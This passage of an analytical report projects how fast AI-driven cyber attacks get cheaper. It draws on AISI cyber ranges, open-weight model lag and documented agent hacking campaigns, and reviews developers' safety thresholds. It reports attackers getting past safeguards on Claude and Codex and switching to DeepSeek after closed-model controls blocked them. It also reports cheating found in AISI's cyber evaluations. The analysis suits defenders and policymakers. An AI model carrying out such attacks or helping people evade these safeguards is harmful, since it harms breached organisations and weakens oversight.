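AISI's cyber ranges omit most of these obstacles. They have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalties for setting off alarms. The networks are small, and the attacker starts with access, so the measured cost excludes getting in. The measured cost per success is therefore too low for a well-defended organisation, by an unknown amount. If a model would never succeed against a defended version of the range, its cost per success there is undefined.

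Cheating can also make the figure too low, because any run that a tester wrongly counts as a success lowers the apparent cost per success. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Benchmarks also omit some things that could make real attacks cheaper. AISI uses a simple agent setup, and a skilled attacker could probably get more out of the same model. Real networks may also contain the remains of earlier break-ins. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money.

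The effect of network defences on how fast an attack gets cheaper is harder to judge than their effect on its cost. Costs other than running the model would slow the decline, but success rates on a defended network probably start lower, so better models have more room to raise them and speed the decline.

Defenders will also use cheaper AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists strengthening systems, detecting intrusions and automating the response among the uses. But more tokens may help defenders less than they help attackers. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending cap on a set of defensive investigations, from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Stronger models scored above 90% at the lower cap, so V4 Flash was limited by its ability rather than its budget. CNAS adds that a defender has to protect every system,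 while an attacker can spend a whole budget on one.

AISI said in April 2026 that it would test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. As of late October, its blog index listed no post devoted to the results.

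## How long until an attack that costs hundreds of dollars costs one dollar?

If the cost of known cyber tasks keeps falling 5x to 13x a year, an attack that costs about $300 in model fees today will cost $1 between late 2028 and late 2030. This assumes model fees are the only cost. The method can't give a date for attacks that no model can carry out yet, because they have no starting price.

### From a rate to a date

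The projection C(t) = C₀ ÷ fᵗ gives the cost on a chosen date. To find the date for a chosen cost, replace C(t) with a target price C* and solve for *t*:

t = ln(C₀ ÷ C*) ÷ ln f

If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 13 each year, it takes ln 300 / ln 13 = 5.70 / 2.56 ≈ 2.2 years to fall from $300 to $1.

| Annual decline factor *f* | Years from $300 to $1 | Date, starting in December 2026 |
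|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 11.2 | February 2038 |
| 5x | 3.5 | June 2030 |
| 10x | 2.5 | May 2029 |
| 13x | 2.2 | February 2029 |
| 50x | 1.5 | May 2028 |

The slowest rate comes from Zhu's whole-market index, which fell 0.51 log points a year. At Zhu's earlier figure of 0.73, the drop to one dollar would have taken 7.8 years. Neither rate suits this estimate well, because an attacker doesn't have to pay the market average. The 50x rate lies between Epoch AI's 40x for GPT-4's science score and the 75x that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached levels of performance.

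A projection of two to four years covers less time than the evidence behind it. Roodman and Bye's detailed data cover about three years, and they say coarser evidence extends the 13x trend back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

Making the target price ten times lower adds only 11 months if the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 13 each year, or 17 months if it falls by a factor of 5. An attack that costs $300 today would reach $10 between April 2028 and January 2029, and 10 cents between January 2030 and November 2031.

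### The age of the capability

A constant rate ignores the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found, from 66% a quarter for a new level to 32% two years later. If the logarithmic rate declines evenly between those points, the total fall after *a* years, for *a* up to two, is:

ln(C₀ ÷ C) = 4.32a − 0.69a²

Setting this equal to 5.70 gives *a* = 1.9 years. For an older capability, the calculation starts partway along the curve, and the cost falls by about 4.7x a year once the capability is two years old.

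| Time since a model first managed the attack | Current annual rate | Years from $300 to $1 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75x | 1.9 | October 2028 |
| One year | 19x | 3.2 | March 2030 |
| Two years | 4.7x | 3.7 | August 2030 |

Two attacks can therefore cost the same today but reach $1 almost two years apart. This difference is larger than the one between 5x and 13x, so a projection requires both the date of the first success and the current price.

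The same curve suggests that most attacks now priced in the hundreds of dollars are fairly new. A two-year-old attack that costs $300 today would have cost about $105,000 when a model first managed it, and a one-year-old attack would have cost about $11,000. Few testers would have paid that much to learn that the attack was possible. So the faster schedule probably fits a typical $300 attack better, though this relies on a curve that nobody has fitted to cyber tasks.

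How fast costs fall after two years is a guess. Suppose the logarithmic rate of decline shrinks by the same proportion each year, which also fits both of Roodman and Bye's figures. A new $300 attack then takes 2.2 years to reach $1 instead of 1.9, but a $300 attack that is already two years old never falls below about $15. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for open-weight models give some reason to doubt such a stall, because they show a decline of more than 4x a year that doesn't come from shrinking profit margins. Still, the dates for old capabilities are much less certain than those for new ones.

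### "The Last Ones" at one dollar

The attack on AISI's simulated corporate network is a harder test case because its starting price is an estimate. A success with Claude Mythos Preview cost at most about $1,420 if a full-length run costs $425, or $2,900 to $3,500 based on Bowley's original figures.

One security company's spending supports the lower figure. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that one analyst used more than 10 billion tokens in a month, which cost $41,700. If most of that was Mythos use, the price was about $4.17 per million tokens, or $417 for 100 million.

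Starting from $1,420 in April 2026, the cost of a success would reach $1 in February 2029 if it falls 13x a year, or in October 2030 if it falls 5x a year. On the schedule that slows with age, it would get there in March 2029. Starting from Bowley's figures instead would delay these dates by three to seven months.

The small number of attempts adds more uncertainty than Bowley's arithmetic does. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the true success rate, which puts the cost per success between $650 and $6,400. If that cost falls 13-fold a year, it would reach one dollar between October 2028 and September 2029, a range of 11 months.

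Better reliability can't lower this cost much further. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the best closed models had finished the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. A model that never failed would cut the average number of attempts per success by a factor of at most 1.7. The rest of the reduction has to come from cheaper runs, which must fall from about $425 to $1 each.

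AISI's runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro already cost an estimated $1.19 each, but V4-Pro couldn't finish the attack. The projected date is therefore a forecast of when a model that cheap will be able to do what Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

### When one dollar is out of reach

Adding a fixed cost *N* for everything except the model changes the formula. If *I* is today's model bill, the time to reach the target is:

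t = ln(I ÷ (C* − N)) ÷ ln f

This works only if *N* is below the target. If a $300 model bill falls 13x a year, the attack's total cost reaches $1 in 2.2 years with no other costs, 2.5 years with 50 cents of other costs, and 3.1 years with 90 cents. If other costs are $1 or more, the total never falls to $1.

At $125 an hour, one dollar buys only 29 seconds of an expert's time. Ten minutes of supervision costs about $21, so even if the model bill fell 13x a year for two years, to $1.78, the attack would still cost almost $23. Tenable warns its customers that defensive work also needs people, because frontier models produce many noisy findings that experienced engineers have to check by hand.

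The cost of human attention may fall too, as RAND's experiment with Claude Code suggests. If it halved every year from $21 while the model bill fell 13x a year, the total would reach $1 after 4.4 years, in the spring of 2031. The model would then account for less than half a cent of that dollar. The date depends mostly on whichever cost falls most slowly, which is unlikely to be the model bill if an attack still needs some human attention.

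### Giving a range of dates

A single date hides how much the answer depends on the inputs. To get the early end of a range, combine the lowest plausible starting cost with the fastest plausible rate. For the late end, combine the highest cost with the slowest rate:

earliest = ln(C₀ low ÷ C*) ÷ ln(f high)

latest = ln(C₀ high ÷ C*) ÷ ln(f low)

Suppose the $300 figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the attack costs $150 and its cost falls 13x a year, it reaches $1 in November 2028. If it costs $600 and its cost falls 5x a year, it reaches $1 in November 2030. Each extreme requires errors in both the starting cost and the rate that shift the date the same way, so the true date is more likely to fall near the middle of the range than at its edges, provided that 5x to 13x is the right range of rates.

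Uncertainty about the rate of decline affects the latest date for a $1 attack far more than the earliest. Zhu's 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.11 to 0.89 log points a year, which would put the date anywhere from 2033 to 2078. The low end is so close to no decline that the interval can't give a useful latest date.

Prices also fall in steps, usually when a new model comes out. At a steady 5x to 13x a year, the cost per success should have fallen by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 in the roughly three months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular found no such fall. The months in these projections come only from arithmetic, and the data support forecasts only to about the nearest half-year. When the same attack is measured again, the new price should replace the old starting price.

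### Testing the formula on past prices

We can check a projection by projecting an old published cost forward and comparing the result with a later price for the same task. We can do this over a few months with AISI's two pairs of models.

| Earlier cost per task | Months later | Predicted at 5x | Predicted at 13x | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | 4 | $8.87 | $6.45 | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
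| $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | 5 | $6.39 | $4.29 | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

The 13x-a-year projection is 5% too high for GLM-5.2, reaching the actual cost of $6.12 about a week late. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost 28 cents, it is 15 times too high and doesn't reach the actual cost until almost 18 months after Opus 4.5 came out. Even a projection of 75x a year gives $2.07 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In both pairs, the real price fell sooner than projected. But two pairs are a small sample, and the second depends on a developer's list price that may be unusually low. The test also isn't fully independent, because Roodman's 13x comes from benchmark data that partly cover the same months.

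A longer test of the formula would be more useful. In April 2024, Fang and colleagues measured a cost of $8.80 per successful exploit with GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. Under the formula, the same result should have cost $1 by February 2025 if costs fell 13x a year, or by August 2025 if they fell 5x. Nobody seems to have published a later price for the same 15 flaws. A rerun today would probably understate the cost of exploiting comparable new flaws, because newer models were probably trained on the original 15 and their solutions.

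### From impossible to cheap in one release

The formula needs a starting price, which unsolved tasks don't have. This is its most serious limit, because the attacks people worry about most are often ones that models can't yet carry out.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, shows how quickly that can change. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

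So a trend line fitted to the cost of breaking into Zero Energy would have had no data until the attack was cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which makes a true success rate below 78% unlikely (at 95% confidence). The cost per success should therefore be close to the average cost of a run, which is probably more than the published $50, since that figure is for the quickest run.

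Caution is also warranted because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 says a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The result also casts doubt on the dates for the easier network, "The Last Ones". If the cost of a successful attack there falls 13x a year from $1,420 in April, it will be about $275 in December. But if Astra can break into a better-protected network for close to $50, it can presumably finish the easier attack for less than $275. At the same 13x a year, a Zero Energy attack that costs $50 in December 2026 would cost $1 in June 2028, eight months before the date projected for "The Last Ones". An easier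 attack shouldn't take longer to become cheap, so the projection from the Mythos price is probably already out of date.

The Zero Energy result suggests that a new capability can be affordable to many people from the start. Denain of Epoch AI expects new capabilities to start out expensive, and that may still be the usual pattern.

Failed attempts provide a little information about price. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, its true success rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence, so its cost per success is more than a third of what the tester has spent. A tester who has spent $3,000 without a success can rule out a cost below $1,000 for that model at that budget, but that limit may not hold for the next model.

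A task may also be labeled "impossible" because the tester stopped too soon. AISI saw some narrow tasks solved only with 10 million to 50 million tokens, which would cost $8.50 to $42.50 per run at 85 cents per million. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would record such a task as unsolved, even though AI could already solve it at that price.

The number of steps a model completes may give some warning of a complete attack when the price can't. AISI found that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" and never finished. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, averaged 11. A model can therefore complete its first attack while averaging only about half the steps.

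No cost is available for Kimi K3's runs. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so a run would have to cost less than $71 for K3's cost per success to be below the $710 estimated for the newer version of Mythos Preview. That threshold is uncertain because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

### What counts as "trivially cheap"?

One dollar is an arbitrary round number. Whether a price is low enough to matter depends on what the attacker compares it with.

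AI can already carry out some attacks for less than a human expert would charge, probably including "The Last Ones" with Mythos Preview. The difference in cost can be much larger on a single task. According to a blog post by the software company MindStudio, AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering problem for $1.73. An expert would need about 12 hours, which would cost $1,500 to $2,280 at Bowley's hourly rates. The $1.73 appears to be the cost of one successful run, so it may exclude failed runs.

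A criminal is more likely to compare the cost with the expected gain. In Xiao and colleagues' search of 2,849 smart contracts, each exploit cost $1,738 to find and would have brought in $1,847 on average, so the attack was already barely worth making, with a profit of $109. If the search became 13 times cheaper and found the same exploits, the cost would fall to $134 and the profit would rise to $1,713.

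The most demanding standard is a price low enough to try the attack on every possible target. Here the relevant price is the cost per attempt, and it has to satisfy:

cost per attempt < share of targets where the attack works × gain per success

In the smart-contract search, the attack worked on 2 of the 2,849 contracts, so an attempt was worth about $1.30 on average and cost $1.22. At a thirteenth of that price, about 9 cents, the search would break even if only one contract in 20,000 were vulnerable. For this kind of attack, indiscriminate searching became profitable at about a dollar per target. The threshold would be higher where a success is worth more or vulnerable targets are more common.

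Irregular thinks cost is an important barrier mainly for attackers who have limited resources, target many systems, and don't need every attempt to work. A $300 bill would hardly matter to someone attacking one valuable target. But 10,000 successful attacks would cost $3 million at $300 each and $10,000 at $1 each.

Defenders' spending also matters. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who argues that securing a system now requires spending more tokens finding its weaknesses than attackers will spend exploiting them. If tokens get cheaper for both sides equally, a defender who keeps spending the same amount can also search more thoroughly, but an owner who doesn't search for weaknesses won't benefit.

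## When does a low price put the capability in attackers' hands?

The projected dates assume that an attacker can use whichever model is cheapest, which often isn't true. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, carried out its $50 break-in on Zero Energy with its cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't arrange. An attack becomes widely available when it is cheap and attackers can get a model that will carry it out. These two conditions can be met many months apart.

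### What control over access does

The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, check who its customers are and ban those who misuse it. The list price doesn't reflect these controls, but they change what an attacker gets for the money. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, cost very little per attempt but was nearly useless to Kassianik and colleagues until OpenAI verified their account.

Publishing a model's weights removes these controls for good because, as AISI notes, monitoring, filtering and bans only work while the developer controls access.

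Developers don't always release a model's weights when they release the model. In August 2026, Z.AI was holding back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It takes longer still before people can run a capable model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI of up to a year earlier. When a model runs on an attacker's own computer, not even a cloud company can notice misuse.

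These controls affect which models attackers choose. Forkast reports that in a campaign that came to light in July 2026, the attacker picked DeepSeek because the controls on Claude and OpenAI's models had blocked the work. The attacker used DeepSeek's own service rather than running the public weights, so the choice depended on how strictly the provider policed its customers.

But criminals misuse closed models too. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who got past most of the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents despite having little skill. Other attackers use somebody else's account, so they pay nothing for tokens. Closed access delays misuse and deters some attackers, but it doesn't stop them all.

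### How far open-weight models lag on cyber

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding closed models that performed about as well as each open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. On the 70 narrow tasks, each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at all four difficulty levels, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the cyber ranges, AISI compared the average number of attack steps each model completed over ten runs. GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

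That gives a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The US government's CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, which supports the four-month figure. However, CAISI judged the model "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, was as good at hacking as the best closed model had been 6 to 7 months earlier. It measured this with its Cyber ECI, a cyber version of the index it uses to combine many test results into one score. On the general index, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so they seem to be further behind on hacking than on most other things.

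It isn't clear whether the gap is still narrowing. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, and closed models made a large jump in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months is counted from GLM-5.3's debut in August, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of January or February, which were at about the level of Opus 4.6 and came before the jump. AISI warned in July that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce that jump.

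There is one early sign that they might do so quickly. Kimi K3, which finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, came out only three months after Mythos Preview first finished it. One success is weak evidence, but an attacker who can afford to keep trying doesn't need a model that succeeds reliably.

### The later of two dates

Wide access to an attack begins when the later of two conditions is met. The cost per success has to fall to what attackers will pay, and a model that can do the attack has to leave its developer's control. Counting in years from the first success by a closed model:

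time to wide access = max( ln(C₀ ÷ C\*) ÷ ln *f* , L )

The first term is the earlier formula for reaching a target price, except that C\* is now what attackers will pay. L is the open-weight lag. If C₀ is more than C\* × f^L, the price condition is met last. Otherwise, the access condition is met last.

A reasonable figure to try for C\* is $50. One criminal paid about that much for each of more than 100 break-ins in autumn 2026, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The table gives the highest starting cost that would still fall to C\* before attackers gain access. The last column uses the curve, described earlier, on which a new capability gets cheaper fastest at first.

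| Open-weight lag | 5x a year | 13x a year | Curve for new capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $86 | $118 | $195 |
| 7 months | $128 | $223 | $490 |

So the lag mainly protects people from attacks that are already cheap, or nearly cheap, when a closed model can first carry them out. If an attack costs $1,000 at first, open-weight models will probably be able to carry it out long before the cost falls to $50.

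Zero Energy already meets the price condition, at about $50 per success. If open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months after the December 2026 announcement, wide access begins between April and July 2027. It could begin earlier, since the closed models existed before AISI announced the result, or later, if the jump in capability proves hard to copy.

In an October 2026 experiment by Epoch AI, by contrast, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Because the model is open-weight, price is the only remaining barrier for attackers. If the cost falls 5x to 13x a year, it would reach $50 between December 2027 and September 2028.

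When a low price puts the capability in attackers' hands depends heavily on who the attacker is. A group willing to spend $10,000 on one valuable target can afford the capability almost immediately and only needs access to it. Someone who wants to attack thousands of small websites needs access too, but also has to wait for the price to fall.

The formula also wrongly treats the two dates as independent. After a release, the relevant price is that of the open-weight model, which was the cheaper one in both of AISI's pairs, so a release can satisfy both conditions on the same day. L is an average over very few models, and a developer could publish the weights of a stronger one next week.

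### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what falling costs do to the gap between rich and poor developers. In their model, money buys computing operations and operations produce performance:

performance = f_a( f_h(investment) )

The function f_h depends on how much computing a dollar buys, and f_a depends on how well the training methods use that computing. As both improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less money, which they call the access effect. The same money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Their example of the access effect is training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8x a year.

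As AI gets cheaper, the biggest spender is the first to reach the performance a given capability requires. A mid-sized company reaches it some time later, and eventually an individual does. The improvements that make AI cheaper also raise the biggest spender's performance, so by the time the individual has the old capability, the biggest spender has a newer one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at a few large developers, where governments can look for them, and then spread.

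Pilz and colleagues write about the cost of training a model, but a criminal who breaks into web shops doesn't train one. They acknowledge that when a developer releases a model's parameters, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it, and nobody can undo the release. After that, who can use the model depends on how much it costs to run.

Pilz and colleagues also expected the leaders' advantage in performance to grow, because leaders raise their spending faster than anyone else. AISI's finding that the lag on cyber had shrunk by July 2026 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because AISI measured the lag in time. If progress speeds up, the performance gap can grow while the lag gets shorter. Epoch AI puts the four-month general lag of 2026 at 8 points on its index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart.

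For ordinary crime, the most important part of Pilz and colleagues' argument is that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Once a task is almost solved, better performance adds nothing and the followers catch up. Their example is reading handwritten digits, where software passed 99% accuracy two decades ago. Breaking into a badly maintained website may be similar. Open-weight models are six months behind the best closed ones, but that lag only protects systems that the newest models are needed to break, so it doesn't help the website's owner if last winter's model can already get in.

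### What attackers have done with it

The campaign behind the $50 figure is the best-documented case so far. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen instances of an agent platform that users had accidentally left exposed on the internet, and watched criminals at work. The most prolific, a Chinese-speaking hacker, began on 25 September 2026 by giving agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Within about three weeks, the agents had attacked more than 1,200 online shopping sites and broken into more than 100 companies' websites, including those of the tractor maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours.

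Fagerland estimated the token bill at $5,000, or about $4 per site tried. With a success rate of roughly 8%, that is about $50 per success. Unlike most test results, the $50 includes failed attempts, but it is an outside estimate and excludes servers and the hacker's time. The agents appear to have used DeepSeek together with Claude Code. Claude Code is a tool for running agents, not a model, so the story doesn't show which model did how much of the work.

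The harm is also uncertain. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. Deere saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support pages. Breaking into one of these sites achieves much less than taking over a corporate network, so the $50 isn't comparable to the cost of finishing "The Last Ones".

Other campaigns did more damage or broke into a much smaller share of their targets. In September, the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented an agent-driven campaign that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. The attacker who turned to DeepSeek in July scanned more than 460 targets and got into at least three organisations, CybersecAsia reports. That is under 1% of the targets, although a scan may take far less effort than the attempts Fagerland watched.

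Someone has now had AI run almost an entire hacking campaign on request, using DeepSeek for at least part of it. A few months earlier, shortly after the 14-company case became public, a Lawfare article held that open-weight models were speeding up expert hackers, but that criminals couldn't simply ask such a model to run a whole campaign.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Simple attacks therefore now meet both conditions for wide access.

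Yet Epoch AI found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Both findings can be true, because the NCSC dates the rise from the month of Epoch AI's second poll. The NCSC also hears from organisations, whereas the poll asked individuals, who may not learn for months that a shop has lost their data.

A poll can also miss a sizeable change. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) had 2,015 respondents from an Ipsos panel. If the cyber polls were about as large and one adult in ten reported an incident in June, the share would have had to reach nearly 12% before the rise could be distinguished from sampling error. The polls are good evidence against a very large rise in incidents over the summer of 2026, but they provide little evidence about the autumn.

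The NCSC's own statements also need reconciling. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC announced the marked rise, experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Perhaps evidence of the rise emerged in those three weeks. Or attackers may so far be using AI mostly for attacks they would have made anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than the total.

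### Was cost ever the obstacle?

Token prices have been falling since at least 2023, but the NCSC dates the marked rise in attacks to September 2026. If prices had been holding attackers back, attacks should have grown steadily as prices fell. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks autonomous attacks have spread mainly because the tools have become much better over the past year or so, both at working with code and at acting on their own (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*).

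The low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies fits that explanation. The attacker's prompts were often vague, and Claude filled in the gaps. The attacker lacked expertise, and lower prices would not have made up for that when models could not yet do the work.

Cost does matter in another way, because skilled labour is expensive. At $125 an hour, the low end of Bowley's rates, $5,000 buys 40 hours of an expert's time, or two minutes for each of the 1,200 sites. Nobody could have run the autumn campaign with so little expert time. Criminals may value their own time at far less, but even at a tenth of the rate they would have had only 20 minutes per site. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, NorForge also concludes that small online shops have become worth attacking for the first time. Carlini and colleagues had predicted this in 2025.

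So the cost of labour was the obstacle until models could do the work. Token prices now determine how many sites the hacker can attack. If they fall 13-fold in a year, the same $5,000 would cover about 15,600 sites and, at the same success rate, lead to 1,300 break-ins. At that point the hacker would probably run short of something else, such as suitable targets or time to make money from each one.

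Cost may never have mattered much to well-funded attackers. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but leave their goals largely unchanged. Cheap tokens therefore affect how many attacks there are more than who the most dangerous attackers are.

### Defenders' costs are falling too

Defenders pay the same falling prices, usually with better access. The owner of one of those 1,200 sites could have run a similar search on it for about $4, based on the campaign's averages, so the price of tokens can't be what stops these owners from protecting themselves. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses involved in the attacks it has seen are new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The agents are also noisy, so anyone looking for them can detect them easily.

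Large software makers are already using the advantage. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that big providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues recommended a similar approach, using the strongest models to find weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. The open-weight lag determines how long that head start lasts. Pilz and colleagues added that a leader whose model is no better than the attackers' can still run many more copies of it.

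Every published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment used the gap between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. At $1,000 each, such exploits are too expensive for petty crime, but they would cost $77 after a year if the price falls 13x in that time. If cheap AI helps defenders publish more fixes without delivering them faster, some of the benefit goes to attackers.

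Extra computing may also help attackers more than defenders. When Kassianik and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, each doubling of the spending cap raised its score by about 7.4 points on the offensive exercises and 0.9 on the defensive investigations.

That eightfold difference comes from one model on two unrelated sets of tasks. The investigations also cover only part of a defender's job. Searching your own software for flaws is much like an attacker's search, and extra computing should help both equally. But after the search, the attacker is done, while the defender still has to write, test and install a repair.

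Controls on access can get in defenders' way as well. When an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company first tried a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked its request. It then used the open-weight GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case is a better argument for giving defenders verified access to closed models than for releasing weights, because verified access would have solved the same problem.

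The NCSC thinks attackers will benefit more in the short term. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, has said that autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. According to Futurescot, the agency's longer-term plan is for "red" agents to search a system for weaknesses while "blue" agents detect and contain intrusions as they happen. After the Zero Energy result, its advice was simply to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Most of the cost of both measures is staff time, so it doesn't fall 13-fold in a year.

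## When should assessment thresholds be set if costs keep falling?

Patches and safeguards take time to prepare, so the work has to start while attacks are still too expensive to be common. AI companies decide when to start by setting assessment thresholds, which are results that require them to test a model further or add safeguards. The leading companies' thresholds for hacking mostly describe what a model can do, regardless of cost. On plausible assumptions, a threshold based on cost would have to be 7 to 130 times the price at which harm becomes likely.

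### What current frameworks require

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the cyber thresholds that six members of this industry body had in January 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None includes a price. Most depend on whether a model significantly helps unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, or can carry out a whole attack by itself. The Forum counts a reduction in the "expertise, resources, or time" an attack requires as help, but it doesn't say how large the reduction must be, and it concedes that developers must judge for themselves how much help is "significant".

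The wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to a cost threshold. A model reaches the "High" level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the cost of an attack can be one of those bottlenecks. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", it must have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

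The cyber level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no cost term either. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". However, Google adds a safety margin by setting "alert thresholds" below the level, meant to warn that a model may reach it before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for this margin to be adequate, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. A cost trigger needs the same reasoning, but the framework puts no numbers on it. For test budgets, the framework specifies only "appropriate" inference compute, which is the computing a model uses while it works.

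The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic handles cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a California law. The framework sorts model capabilities into tiers.

Both companies do mention cost in their thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google's is met if AI could do the work of any of its AI research teams at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". So both already accept that an ability matters more once it is affordable, and that seems no less true of hacking.

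The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It lists cyber offence among the risks they must assess. Each company defines its own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and allows for a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the next tier, which makes the Code the most explicit of these documents about forecasting. The Code calls for enough computing power to run long, repeated tests, but sets no amount. It also specifies no price, though a company could add cost per success to its tiers.

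METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows how a developer might write this up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with the Code and California's law, and depends partly on legal compute thresholds. The Forum considers compute thresholds the easiest to measure, but notes that more training compute doesn't always mean more risk.

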